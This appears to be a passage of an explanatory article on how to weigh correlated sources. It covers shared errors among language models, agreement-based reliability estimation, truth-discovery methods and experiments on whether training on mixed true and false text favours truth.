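The training text of language models contains both kinds of correlation. A local newspaper's mistake may spread to a few neighbouring papers, but thousands of such small errors tend to cancel out. Where authors' errors are unrelated, a model can average them out and be more accurate than the individual authors. But a mistake in a standard textbook, or an assumption that a whole profession learned as students, affects almost everything written on the subject.

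In pretraining, it makes no difference how authors came to write what they did. Suppose that, of the 100 authors in the earlier example, the 80 who wrote the falsehood all copied one author, while the 20 who wrote the truth each investigated separately. Suppose also that each separate inquiry is right 60% of the time. There are then 20 inquiries supporting the truth and one supporting the falsehood. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the evidence favours the truth by more than 2,000 to 1. A model that has learned to predict these authors well still gives the falsehood a probability of 0.8.

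Developers usually delete word-for-word copies of documents before training, but an article that paraphrases another still looks like a new source. Even deleting every paraphrase wouldn't make the remaining authors independent, since they may have gone to the same lectures. To discount sources correctly, a model would need to estimate how reliable each one is and which ones share errors.

### Asking several models

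People who doubt one model's answer often ask other models the same question. Developers also take a majority vote among models or use a panel of them to grade another model's work. Whether this helps depends on how correlated the models' errors are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. Choosing more accurate models therefore does not automatically produce a better panel of sources.

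Models also appear to be less diverse than people. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked 18 models to judge whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping groups such as men and women. They measured similarity by the Q-statistic, which is 0 when two respondents' errors are unrelated and approaches 1 when they tend to be right and wrong together. Q averaged 0.855 between models and 0.387 between people who had judged the same headlines. It is not the *r* in the formula for the effective number and is usually higher. Averaging the answers of eight models raised accuracy from 61% to 65%. Averaging people's answers raised it more, from 55% to 61%. Averaging also failed to remove shared biases. On altered headlines about men and women, only a minority of the models showed a significant bias, but their average did. The best results came from mixed groups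 of people and strong models, with each member's answers weighted by how well that member had done.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. No number of similarly correlated models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of the 1,000 items, almost the same as its best member, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the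 correlation.

Kohli's answer key was itself the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared "errors" may be items on which the annotators were wrong or the wording was ambiguous. Such items probably do not explain most of the result, because the correlation was 0.44 on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, which had a fixed answer key.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a still higher figure for forecasting. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 yes-or-no questions about events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause. But chance events also produce correlated errors. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 10% probability and it happens, their forecasts have the same large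 error even though neither forecaster made a mistake. The 0.77 therefore overstates how far the models share misconceptions.

Newer models have the same problem. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing the models' responses together, since text with shared patterns compresses into a smaller file. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, beyond what the pair's error rates and the general appeal of each wrong option would predict. On a scale with a maximum of 1, this excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models helps, but even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than predicted. The measure also leaves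 out wrong answers that attract all the models alike, which are the most dangerous errors for a panel.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

### Where agreement between models works

Agreement is much better evidence when sources that are wrong tend to give different wrong answers. Suppose two independent models are each right 60% of the time on questions with ten possible answers. If their errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, they will seldom give the same wrong answer, and an answer they agree on is right 95% of the time. If every error falls on the same tempting wrong answer, an answer they agree on is right only 69% of the time.

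Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that agreement was a more reliable sign of truth in mathematics than in science. Four models from different companies agreed unanimously on 85% of the problems in the MATH-500 test, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. A slip in a calculation can lead to almost any number, so models that slip separately are unlikely to agree. On the science questions, however, the models sometimes misapplied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. Liu calls the rate at which a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor". No rule based on agreement can detect these errors, because the models look most confident where they share a mistake.

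In Liu's tests, the correlation between the errors of models from different companies was 0.47, higher than in Kohli's. This correlation measures only whether models miss the same questions. The panel still did well on mathematics because models that missed the same question could give different wrong answers. Asking one model repeatedly was less useful, and the correlation between its errors was 0.68. On 30 hard competition problems, four different models reached 70% by majority vote, while 32 attempts by one model reached 43%.

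### Why a model is not a second witness to its sources

Suppose a reader finds a composer's date of birth in an online encyclopedia and asks a chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot gives the same date, but its developers trained it on the encyclopedia and on many pages that copied the date from there. Under Goldman's test, we should ask how likely the chatbot would be to agree if the encyclopedia were wrong. If it repeats the encyclopedia's date 95% of the time when the date is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds that the date is right by only 1.06. A second chatbot trained on the same pages would add even less, and a chatbot that searches the web and cites the encyclopedia would add nothing.

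The model's answer is stronger evidence if the corpus also holds a baptismal record or a letter from the composer's mother, and if the model would follow these over the encyclopedia when they disagree. But a reader who sees only the date can't tell whether both conditions hold. The encyclopedia can also depend on a chatbot. If its editor took the date from one, the page and the chatbot are a single source, even though a person wrote the page.

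## Can reliable sources be identified without an answer key?

To weigh sources properly, we need to know how often each one is right. We can test them against an *answer key*, a set of questions whose true answers we know independently of the sources. But often no key exists, and when one does, the people who wrote it may share the sources' mistakes. If the sources have answered many of the same questions, we can instead calculate how accurate each one is from how often they agree with each other, under some assumptions.

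*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate how reliable each observer is from medical records when nobody has the patient's true response to check the observers against. The idea is easiest to see with three sources.

### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose A, B and C answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. A and B give the same answer 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and symmetric in the sense that each source errs as often when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are *a* and *b*,

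agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The algebra is simpler if we describe each source by its edge over chance, 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for a source that never errs. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 then gives the product of the two edges:

- A's edge × B's edge = 0.48
- A's edge × C's edge = 0.32
- B's edge × C's edge = 0.24

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of A's edge. A's edge is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. The same steps, which don't require looking up any answers, give accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C.

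But 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce exactly the same agreement rates, because two sources that are nearly always wrong agree as often as two that are nearly always right. No amount of further data can distinguish these solutions, so we have to assume that most of the sources beat chance. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) gives the calculation as a single formula and assumes that every source beats chance, since a person who is wrong more than half the time does worse than guessing. *Embroid* (2023) makes the same assumption. It is reasonable for a broad mixture of questions but not for a list of popular misconceptions, on which most people may well do worse than chance.

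The results can still be useful when sources' errors aren't fully independent. Joglekar and colleagues tested their formula on people who had compared sports photographs, sorted images or graded other students' work. Hard tasks caused many of them to err together, yet the calculated margins of error contained the true error rates at least about as often as they should have, except at low confidence levels in the grading data. Difficulty that affects everyone raises all the agreement rates, so it distorts comparisons between sources less than an error that only some of them share.

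### The general procedure

Dawid and Skene's method handles any number of sources and questions with more than two answers. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, it gives each source a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often that source gives each answer when each answer is true. If a doctor habitually records mild cases as moderate, the table will show it, and that doctor's "moderate" will count as partial evidence for "mild". The calculation goes round in a loop:

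1. Start with a provisional answer to every question, such as the majority's.
2. Estimate each source's table by comparing its answers with the provisional ones.
3. Use Bayes' rule and these tables to work out the probability of each possible answer to each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The resulting weights can overturn a majority when, for example, A is 90% accurate and B and C are each 70% accurate. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and only A says yes, the odds of yes are 9 × 3/7 × 3/7, or 81 to 49. If B is instead 80% accurate, as in the first example, the odds are 27 to 28, almost a tie.

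Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, applied a similar idea to language models. They estimated the accuracies of four models from their agreement with each other and weighted their votes accordingly. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this raised accuracy from 89.3% for a simple majority to 90.4%. The best single model reached 91.0%, but identifying it would have required the answer key. On the 13,886 questions where at least two models chose the same wrong answer, the weighted vote was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the simple majority.

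### Truth discovery on the web

Computer scientists have developed many methods, called *truth discovery*, for identifying reliable sources without an answer key when web pages or databases contradict each other. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), these methods share the principle that a source gets a high weight if it supplies information that appears true, and information appears true if sources with high weights support it.

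Their illustration has three sources that give birthplaces for six politicians. Two sources say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya and one says Hawaii. A majority vote returns Kenya, while truth discovery can return Hawaii by giving more weight to the source that does better overall. But weighting each source by how often it agrees with the majority isn't enough here. At least two sources agree on five of the politicians. Of those five, the Hawaii source is with the majority on four, one Kenya source on four, and the other Kenya source on two. If votes count in proportion to these scores, Kenya still wins, by 1.2 (0.8 + 0.4) to 0.8. Hawaii wins only under a harsher rule, for example one that treats a usually mistaken source's support for an answer as evidence against it.

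The starting point also matters because most methods begin by weighting all sources equally, so the majority decides which sources look reliable in the first round. Li and colleagues mention a task in which 18 programs extracted facts from text, and 62% of the true responses came from only one or two of them. A method that initially trusted the majority would have started with poor estimates of reliability. Even a small set of known answers can improve the results, which suggests that a short answer key is worth having when a full one is unavailable.

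Most truth-discovery methods also assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything. Such a method would have given the medical textbooks of 1980 a high weight because of their accounts of broken bones and appendicitis, then applied that weight to their mistaken account of ulcers. Some later methods estimate a separate reliability for each subject. That helps with a source that is good on history and poor on medicine, but within a subject, a source's correct answers still raise the weight given to its wrong ones.

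### When two sources share an error

The greatest danger is a group of sources that make the same mistakes. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer because one copies the other. A agrees with each of them 66% of the time, and they always agree with each other. The three-source formula then estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and A is 66% accurate, which ranks the best source last.

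A much weaker connection between B and C is enough to make the formula's estimates wrong. If the correlation between their errors is only about 0.19, the formula puts all three sources at about 78%. At 0.39, the average that Kohli measured among nine language models, it puts B and C at 85% and A at 73%.

A fourth source, D, might seem to solve the problem. Four sources have six agreement rates but only four accuracies to estimate, so a set of rates that doesn't fit would show that some of the sources are not independent. Suppose D is independent and right 80% of the time, and half the true answers are yes. The six rates indeed don't fit four independent sources. But two explanations fit them equally well:

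- A and D are independent and right 90% and 80% of the time, while B and C are copies that are right 70% of the time.
- B and C are independent and never wrong, while A and D are right only 66% and 62% of the time and tend to make the same mistakes.

For each combination of answers, both explanations predict the same frequency, so asking the four sources more questions would not show which explanation is right. An investigator would need other information, such as publication dates or the knowledge that infallible sources are rare.

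Methods for detecting copying usually rely on shared mistakes. If two websites give the same wrong birthplace for several obscure politicians, one has probably copied the other, since separate errors would seldom coincide. Some methods alternate between estimating who copied whom and estimating which answers are true, using each estimate to improve the other. As Li and colleagues note, relying on shared mistakes doesn't work when the copied source is a good one, because there are few mistakes to find. Widespread errors are also a problem. While a method still treats such an error as the truth, the sources that share it appear to agree on a correct answer, so their agreement doesn't suggest copying.

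### The surprisingly popular answer

All these methods need many questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduces a method that needs only one. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method chooses the answer that proves more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no tend to know about Harrisburg and expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it, so "no", the correct answer, is more popular than predicted.

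Asking people how confident they are would not have been enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions that receive identical votes and identical confidence levels but have different answers:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would say yes if it were | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would say yes if it were not | 67% | 17% |
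| Share who do say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share saying yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In this model, people know what share of the vote an answer would get if it were true and what share it would get if it were false, but they don't know whether it is true. Their predictions therefore fall between the two percentages. Since the true answer always gets more votes than it would if it were false, its actual share exceeds the average prediction.

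In studies covering 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted that answers would split almost evenly, which left the method little opportunity to overturn the majority. It also helped with modern art. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The majority did worse because each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every person.

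The method can find the right answer when the majority is wrong, if some people have the decisive information and the rest can predict fairly well how opinions will divide. It cannot supply information that nobody has. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. For that reason, the method would probably have failed to identify the cause of ulcers in 1980.

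Poor predictions can also make a false answer win. Suppose 5% of people believe a conspiracy theory, but the average guess is 2%. The theory is more popular than predicted, so the method selects it. The mathematical guarantee does not cover such cases because it assumes that respondents reason perfectly from a correct understanding of how opinions arise.

Training text seldom includes explicit predictions of what others will say, but it does include similar statements. A writer who says that most people think Pennsylvania's capital is Philadelphia, but that it is really Harrisburg, has both given an answer and predicted what most people would say. A model could learn that such corrections are often right, but it would also have to learn that promoters of quack remedies introduce their claims in much the same way.

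Ai and colleagues tried a version of the method on models, replacing people's predictions with estimates based on how often the models had agreed on other questions. In a simulation with four sources and two possible answers, this version was right 80% of the time, while a majority vote was right 85% of the time. Their theory assumes that the sources' errors are independent given the true answer, so it doesn't cover the popular misconceptions that the original method was meant to correct.

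### Can a model learn which sources to believe?

Pretraining doesn't include any of these calculations as a separate step. A model might still learn to do something similar, because text from a reliable source helps it predict other text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and facts about 4,000 famous people.

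The researchers replaced people's names with meaningless strings of letters. The first stage of training included questions and answers about these strings, such as what *xyz* did for a living, and separate statements of who each string stood for. Every statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag matched the questions and answers, while those with the second never did. For example, if a statement with the first tag identified *xyz* as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. In the second stage, the model saw statements about new strings, again with the two tags, but no questions or answers that could confirm or contradict them.

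The model then answered questions about the new strings better when the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source in the second, although the training procedure treated both sources identically. The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

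A tag's good record could also outweigh evidence against a particular statement. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the first tag reliable for 95% of the strings and the second unreliable for 95%, the model absorbed false statements with the first tag more than true ones with the second, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones. It remains unexplained why the model, when asked directly for the name behind a string, did best on strings whose statements carried a tag it had never seen before, better even than on those with the reliable tag.

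The experiment used artificial data, and models may not learn about real publishers in the same way. If they do, they learn which sources fit the rest of the corpus. The questions and answers in the first stage served as an answer key, but they were only more text, and the model would have learned to prefer the same tag if all the answers had been false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore come to treat conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings as reliable because they appear to support one another. Developers could also label sources during training instead of leaving the model to work out which are reliable.

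### What models do when sources conflict

Many chatbots search for documents before answering, and the documents may disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that contradicted each other about an invented person, building or product. They measured how much a model's answer shifted when they attributed the tables to different sources. All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and all preferred newspapers with a large circulation and accounts with many followers.

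The sources were also invented, so the models had no information about the Melvidra News Press's track record. They gave it more weight only because its name sounded like a newspaper's. This is a sensible starting point if newspapers are usually more accurate than strangers, but anyone can give a website such a name.

Repetition had a much larger effect than it should. Schuster and colleagues set a government table against the claim of a social media user, then strengthened the weaker side in three ways:

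- When two users each posted the same table, the models' answers moved towards the users' version by an average of 34 percentage points, and all 13 models now preferred it.
- When one user's table simply appeared twice, the shift was 30 points, and again all the models preferred the repeated version.
- When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government.

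The models responded strongly to an extra copy of a statement from the same user, and weakly when the same number of copies was spread over one more user. This is nearly the opposite of what Goldman's test requires. People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, where a statement seems more accurate to them if they have heard it before.

Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Asking a model which source is more credible is also an unreliable check. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one kind of source as more credible but gave more weight to the other kind when choosing between conflicting tables. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and none was among the strongest commercial systems, so the figures may not apply to those systems.

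The style of a passage can also affect a model's confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, science questions and a passage containing the right answer. The models' stated confidence was higher when the passage cited a reputable source, gave more detail, described recent findings or mentioned a controlled experiment, but their answers were not always more accurate. These features are often signs of careful work, but a dishonest writer can easily add them.

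In another test, the passage gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions rose from 67% with no passage to 85%, about the same as with a proper explanation. Its stated confidence stayed near 84%, compared with 94% with the proper explanation, so it used the guessed answers without stating more confidence in them. When the passage contained false information, accuracy fell by ten percentage points and confidence by only two.

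Further training can reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect by 78% when a government agency and a social media user disagreed, even though the training examples involved only newspapers and private individuals. The trained model also treated two users with separate tables more like two users named on one table, which is right only if the two users are not independent.

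## Does training on mixed true and false text favour the truth?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what authors write, whether or not it is true. Training on a mixture of truth and error could still favour the truth, for two reasons. People who get a question wrong often give different answers, while those who get it right give the same one, so the right answer may be easier to learn. Accurate statements may also tend to appear together. If so, a model that can tell whether a writer is accurate can better predict what that writer will say next. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly by training small models on artificial text in which they control every error.

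### Scattered errors

Someone who knows how to multiply can predict the right answer to a new multiplication problem, but not the slip a careless student will make. A model might therefore learn the rule behind the right answers and fail to learn the errors, even if both are equally common in its corpus. This is related to compression, because a short rule can reproduce thousands of right answers, while random errors must each be recorded separately.

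Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The models learned from problems in arithmetic, algebra, equations and derivatives. In the main experiments, each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For some models, the errors were random and could take several forms on the same problem. Others learned from a *coherent falsehood*, in which all the wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule. For example, a rule that computes *a* × *b* as *a* × (*b* − 1) makes 10 × 5 equal 40.

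One way to test whether a model favours the truth is to compare the probabilities it gives to the right solution and to one wrong solution. After training on random errors, models with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) gave the right solution the higher probability on 87.4% of problems. But a model with no preference for the truth could also do well on this test by reproducing how often each solution appears in its training text. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are right, and eight different errors share the other half equally. The model would give the right solution a probability of 50% and each error 6.25%. It would rate the right solution eight times as likely as any single error, even though it gave the errors a combined probability of 50%.

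The latest version of the paper therefore compares the right solution with every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced. If a model only reproduces the frequencies in its corpus, the right solution gets 50% of the total probability, so a higher share indicates a real preference for it.

| Measure, for 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors | Result | Points above 50% |
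|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the right solution is more probable than one wrong solution | 87.4% | 37.4 |
| Right solution's share when compared with that one wrong solution | 77.6% | 27.6 |
| Right solution's share when compared with all possible wrong solutions | 59.0% | 9.0 |

The models favoured the truth, and the share was almost the same, 59.4%, with a second corpus. But comparing the right solution with only one wrong solution makes the preference look three to four times as large as it is.

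Smaller models showed no preference on the main corpus. The smallest, with 3.5 million parameters, favoured the right solution over a single error on about 65% of problems, but the right solution's share of the total was only about 12%. This share could be low even if the model didn't prefer errors, because a model that can't work out the answer spreads its probability over many possible solutions, all but one of them wrong.

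The average penalty in pretraining is lowest when a model matches the frequencies in its corpus, so pretraining does not reward even the 59% share, which raises the penalty slightly, by about 0.02. The preference probably arises because the model has learned the right solutions better than the errors. If so, the preference could disappear in a model that had learned how often errors occur.

The models still favoured right solutions, relative to their frequency, when errors were in the majority. With two wrong solutions for each right one, frequency alone would give the right solution a 33% share, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 45%. With four wrong solutions for each right one, the figures were 20% and 36%. Each result comes from only two training runs.

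### The claims Krestnikov withdrew

Earlier versions of the paper made stronger claims because they relied on comparisons with a single wrong solution. They reported that even the smallest models favoured the truth, including when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones nine to one.

They also described an experiment in which the wrong solutions followed several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. The smallest model favoured the right solution on 47% of problems when there was one false rule, 78% when there were two and 88% when there were ten. With several false rules, a model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text would also favour the right solution over any one of the wrong ones, because each false rule accounts for only a quarter of all solutions when there are two and a twentieth when there are ten. The increase therefore does not by itself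 show that truth gains an advantage as falsehood becomes harder to compress.

Krestnikov found that the right solution's share, measured against all the wrong ones, stayed flat or fell as the number of rules grew. An experiment that varied the length of the description needed for the errors had the same result. In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov withdraws the claim that these experiments reveal a compression mechanism and treats compression only as the motivation for the work.

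When errors are scattered, a model can also answer correctly without having any preference for the truth. Suppose 40% of the statements about a question give the right answer, and twelve different errors account for 5% each. Most of the statements are false, but the right answer is still the most common one, so a system that gives its most probable answer will be right.

This may partly explain the results when the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions. Those trained on random errors solved 70% of factoring problems and 80% of differentiation problems, compared with 38% and 57% for those trained on a coherent falsehood.

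### Errors that follow a rule

In the main experiments, truth had no advantage over a coherent false rule. The right solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four model sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter on average, which tended to make them more probable.

When there is only one possible wrong solution, comparing it with the right one is a fair test. On this test, the smallest models followed the majority:

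| Right solutions in the corpus | Problems on which the model favoured the right solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47.2% |
| 40% | 27.8% |
| 30% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 9.6% |

In the one exception, the models favoured the truth over a kind of error even though that error also followed a single rule.

An earlier version of the paper added observations to the text, such as a count of 50 items where the false rule had predicted 40, to test whether they would expose the rule. On problems without observations, the models still favoured the right solution only about half the time. The false multiplication rule is always too low by exactly *a*, so a model can learn the discrepancy as another regular pattern without giving up the rule.

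Checks within the solutions had more effect. Krestnikov trained models on solutions that ended by undoing the calculation or substituting the result back into the equation. A false rule then left a discrepancy that varied unpredictably from problem to problem. The smallest models favoured the right solution on 71% of these problems, compared with 47% on problems without checks. At 86 million parameters the figure was 61%. This drop does not show that checks work less well in larger models, because the result relies only on comparing the right solution with a single wrong one, which overstates the preference more in small models.

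### Errors a model can anticipate

Many human errors vary predictably between groups. For example, supporters of rival political parties may hold different false beliefs about the economy, and someone who knows a writer's party can often guess which to expect.

Krestnikov studied a mathematical version of this, in which a *selector* determined which of several wrong solutions appeared. A selector might use one false rule when the first number is odd and another when it is even. A model can learn that pattern, but it can't learn to predict which wrong solution will appear if the selector chooses at random.

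The test scored the right solution against the same set of wrong solutions in each case. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right solution's share was about 55% when the model could not learn the selector and 43% when it could. Many different errors in a corpus therefore give little protection if a model can predict which error will appear.

Other differences between the two corpora weaken the comparison, and it is unclear why the share fell below 50% instead of stopping there. The right solution also remained more probable than the wrong solution that the selector picked. The models with more than a billion parameters were trained on less than half of their corpus, so longer training might change the result.

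### From mathematics to prose

Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had altered names. When the names were altered consistently, the models favoured the true version for 46% to 49% of paragraphs, so truth again had no advantage.

The results for random substitutions are uninformative, because most paragraphs had too many possible false versions to list. Paragraphs with a single name from a small category had few enough to list, about 2,800 on average. But even a model trained only on unaltered text gave the true version less than 6% of the total probability, when a valid measure should have shown nearly 100%.

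These experiments therefore do not show whether scattered errors give truth an advantage in the corpus of a large language model. To find out, researchers would need a measure that works on prose, models trained long enough to show whether the preference lasts, and text with a realistic mixture of scattered, shared and predictable errors. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for truth because one short rule covers endless right answers. No rule gives composers' birthdays, so a model has to memorise the true dates as well as the false ones.

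### The personas hypothesis

A model might also learn to separate truth from error by inferring what kind of writer produced a text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of this idea in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. No writer is right about everything, but those who are right about medicine may resemble those who are right about economics, perhaps because they write formally or accept the same basic facts. A model could group such writers into a truthful "persona" and use it to predict what they would say on other subjects.

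Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chatbot-style model, on correct answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. On the remaining questions, its truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead reduced them to 10%. The questions dealt with unrelated facts, so the model could not have learned the answers to the remaining questions from the ones it was trained on. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia did not help. The model seems to have already had much of the information and to have learned which kind of answer to give.

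But the model may have learned something simpler than truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could score better just by favouring "no". On 83 misconceptions from another collection, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

A second experiment used invented arithmetic. Each operation had two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly designated one as true. They trained a small transformer on equations labelled with the name of the "agent" that produced them. In one version, two agents usually used the true interpretation of all four operations, and a third usually used the false one. The training data also included equations from other agents, but only for three of the operations. For the fourth, the model predicted true answers from agents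 that had been truthful on the other three and false answers from those that had been untruthful.

In another version, each of the three agents shown to the model on all four operations was truthful about a different pair of operations, so the model had no general pattern of truthfulness to learn. It even predicted that the most truthful of the other agents would be wrong on the fourth operation, because the agent most similar to that one was wrong there.

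Joshi and colleagues found information about both the true and the false answer inside the network, whichever kind of agent the model was imitating. This suggests that the model computed both answers and then output the one that fitted the agent. If large models do the same, making them more truthful may mostly require changing which answer they output.

The model learned to sort sources into groups, as in the experiment with tagged statements by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but nothing in its training showed which group was right. Applying the result to large models would require showing that accurate writers in a real corpus resemble each other across subjects, and that a model can recognise them without name tags. The artificial task also made true and false answers equally easy to compute, which may not hold for real tasks.

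### How predicting the next word can require a judgement of truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed style and names as clues. They assumed only that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

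The evidence comes from about 71,000 descriptions of events in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had marked 2.1% of these events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if the false events were scattered at random.

This is weaker support than it may appear, because annotation schemes of this kind record whether a text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is accurate. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is marked false even if the sentence is true. To test the assumption properly, researchers would have to check statements from many documents against an answer key.

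Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial corpus in which the assumption holds perfectly. Each example has four parts: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. A program produces the examples as follows:

1. It picks two subjects, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality.
2. With probability *ρ*, it gives both subjects their correct attributes, Paris and British.
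3. Otherwise, it replaces both attributes with ones drawn at random.

Suppose *ρ* is 80% and there are 512 possible attributes. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair will always give "British" a probability of about 80%. A model that checks the first pair can do better. If the capital is Paris, it can be almost certain that Churchill will be British. If the capital is Rome, it should spread its probability evenly over all 512 attributes. Checking reduces the average penalty on the last attribute from 1.74 to 1.25. With a very large number of attributes, the saving is

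−*ρ* ln *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *ρ*)

The entropy of whether an example is true is greatest, at 0.69 nats, when half the examples are true. It falls to 0.06 nats when 99% are true and to zero when all are. A model can therefore benefit from detecting falsehood only if its corpus contains some.

The researchers trained a single-layer transformer on examples, 99% of which were true. It learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts, but it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first pair. Its internal activity began to separate true first pairs from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, it stopped predicting the correct second attribute after a false first pair.

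A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. When an attribute matches the one the model has memorised for the subject, the contributions of the subject and attribute to the model's internal state largely cancel out. When the attribute is wrong, they don't, which leaves a larger total. Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, then rescales the total to a fixed size. After a true opening, the total is mostly the prediction for the second subject, so rescaling strengthens that prediction. After a false opening, the leftover contributions weaken it.

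### What the model uses the judgement for

A model that has learned to recognise a false opening in this way predicts more falsehood instead of correcting it. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. When it completed a sentence about the language someone speaks, the correct answer was less than a quarter as probable after two false sentences as after two true ones. Getting truthful answers from such a model would therefore also require making it answer as an accurate writer would, perhaps through post-training.

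The artificial corpus also makes truth easy to identify, because the true attribute is the one that occurs most often with a subject, while the false ones are random. If most examples had given Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model would have followed the consensus, memorising Sydney and treating Canberra as the sign of an unreliable writer.

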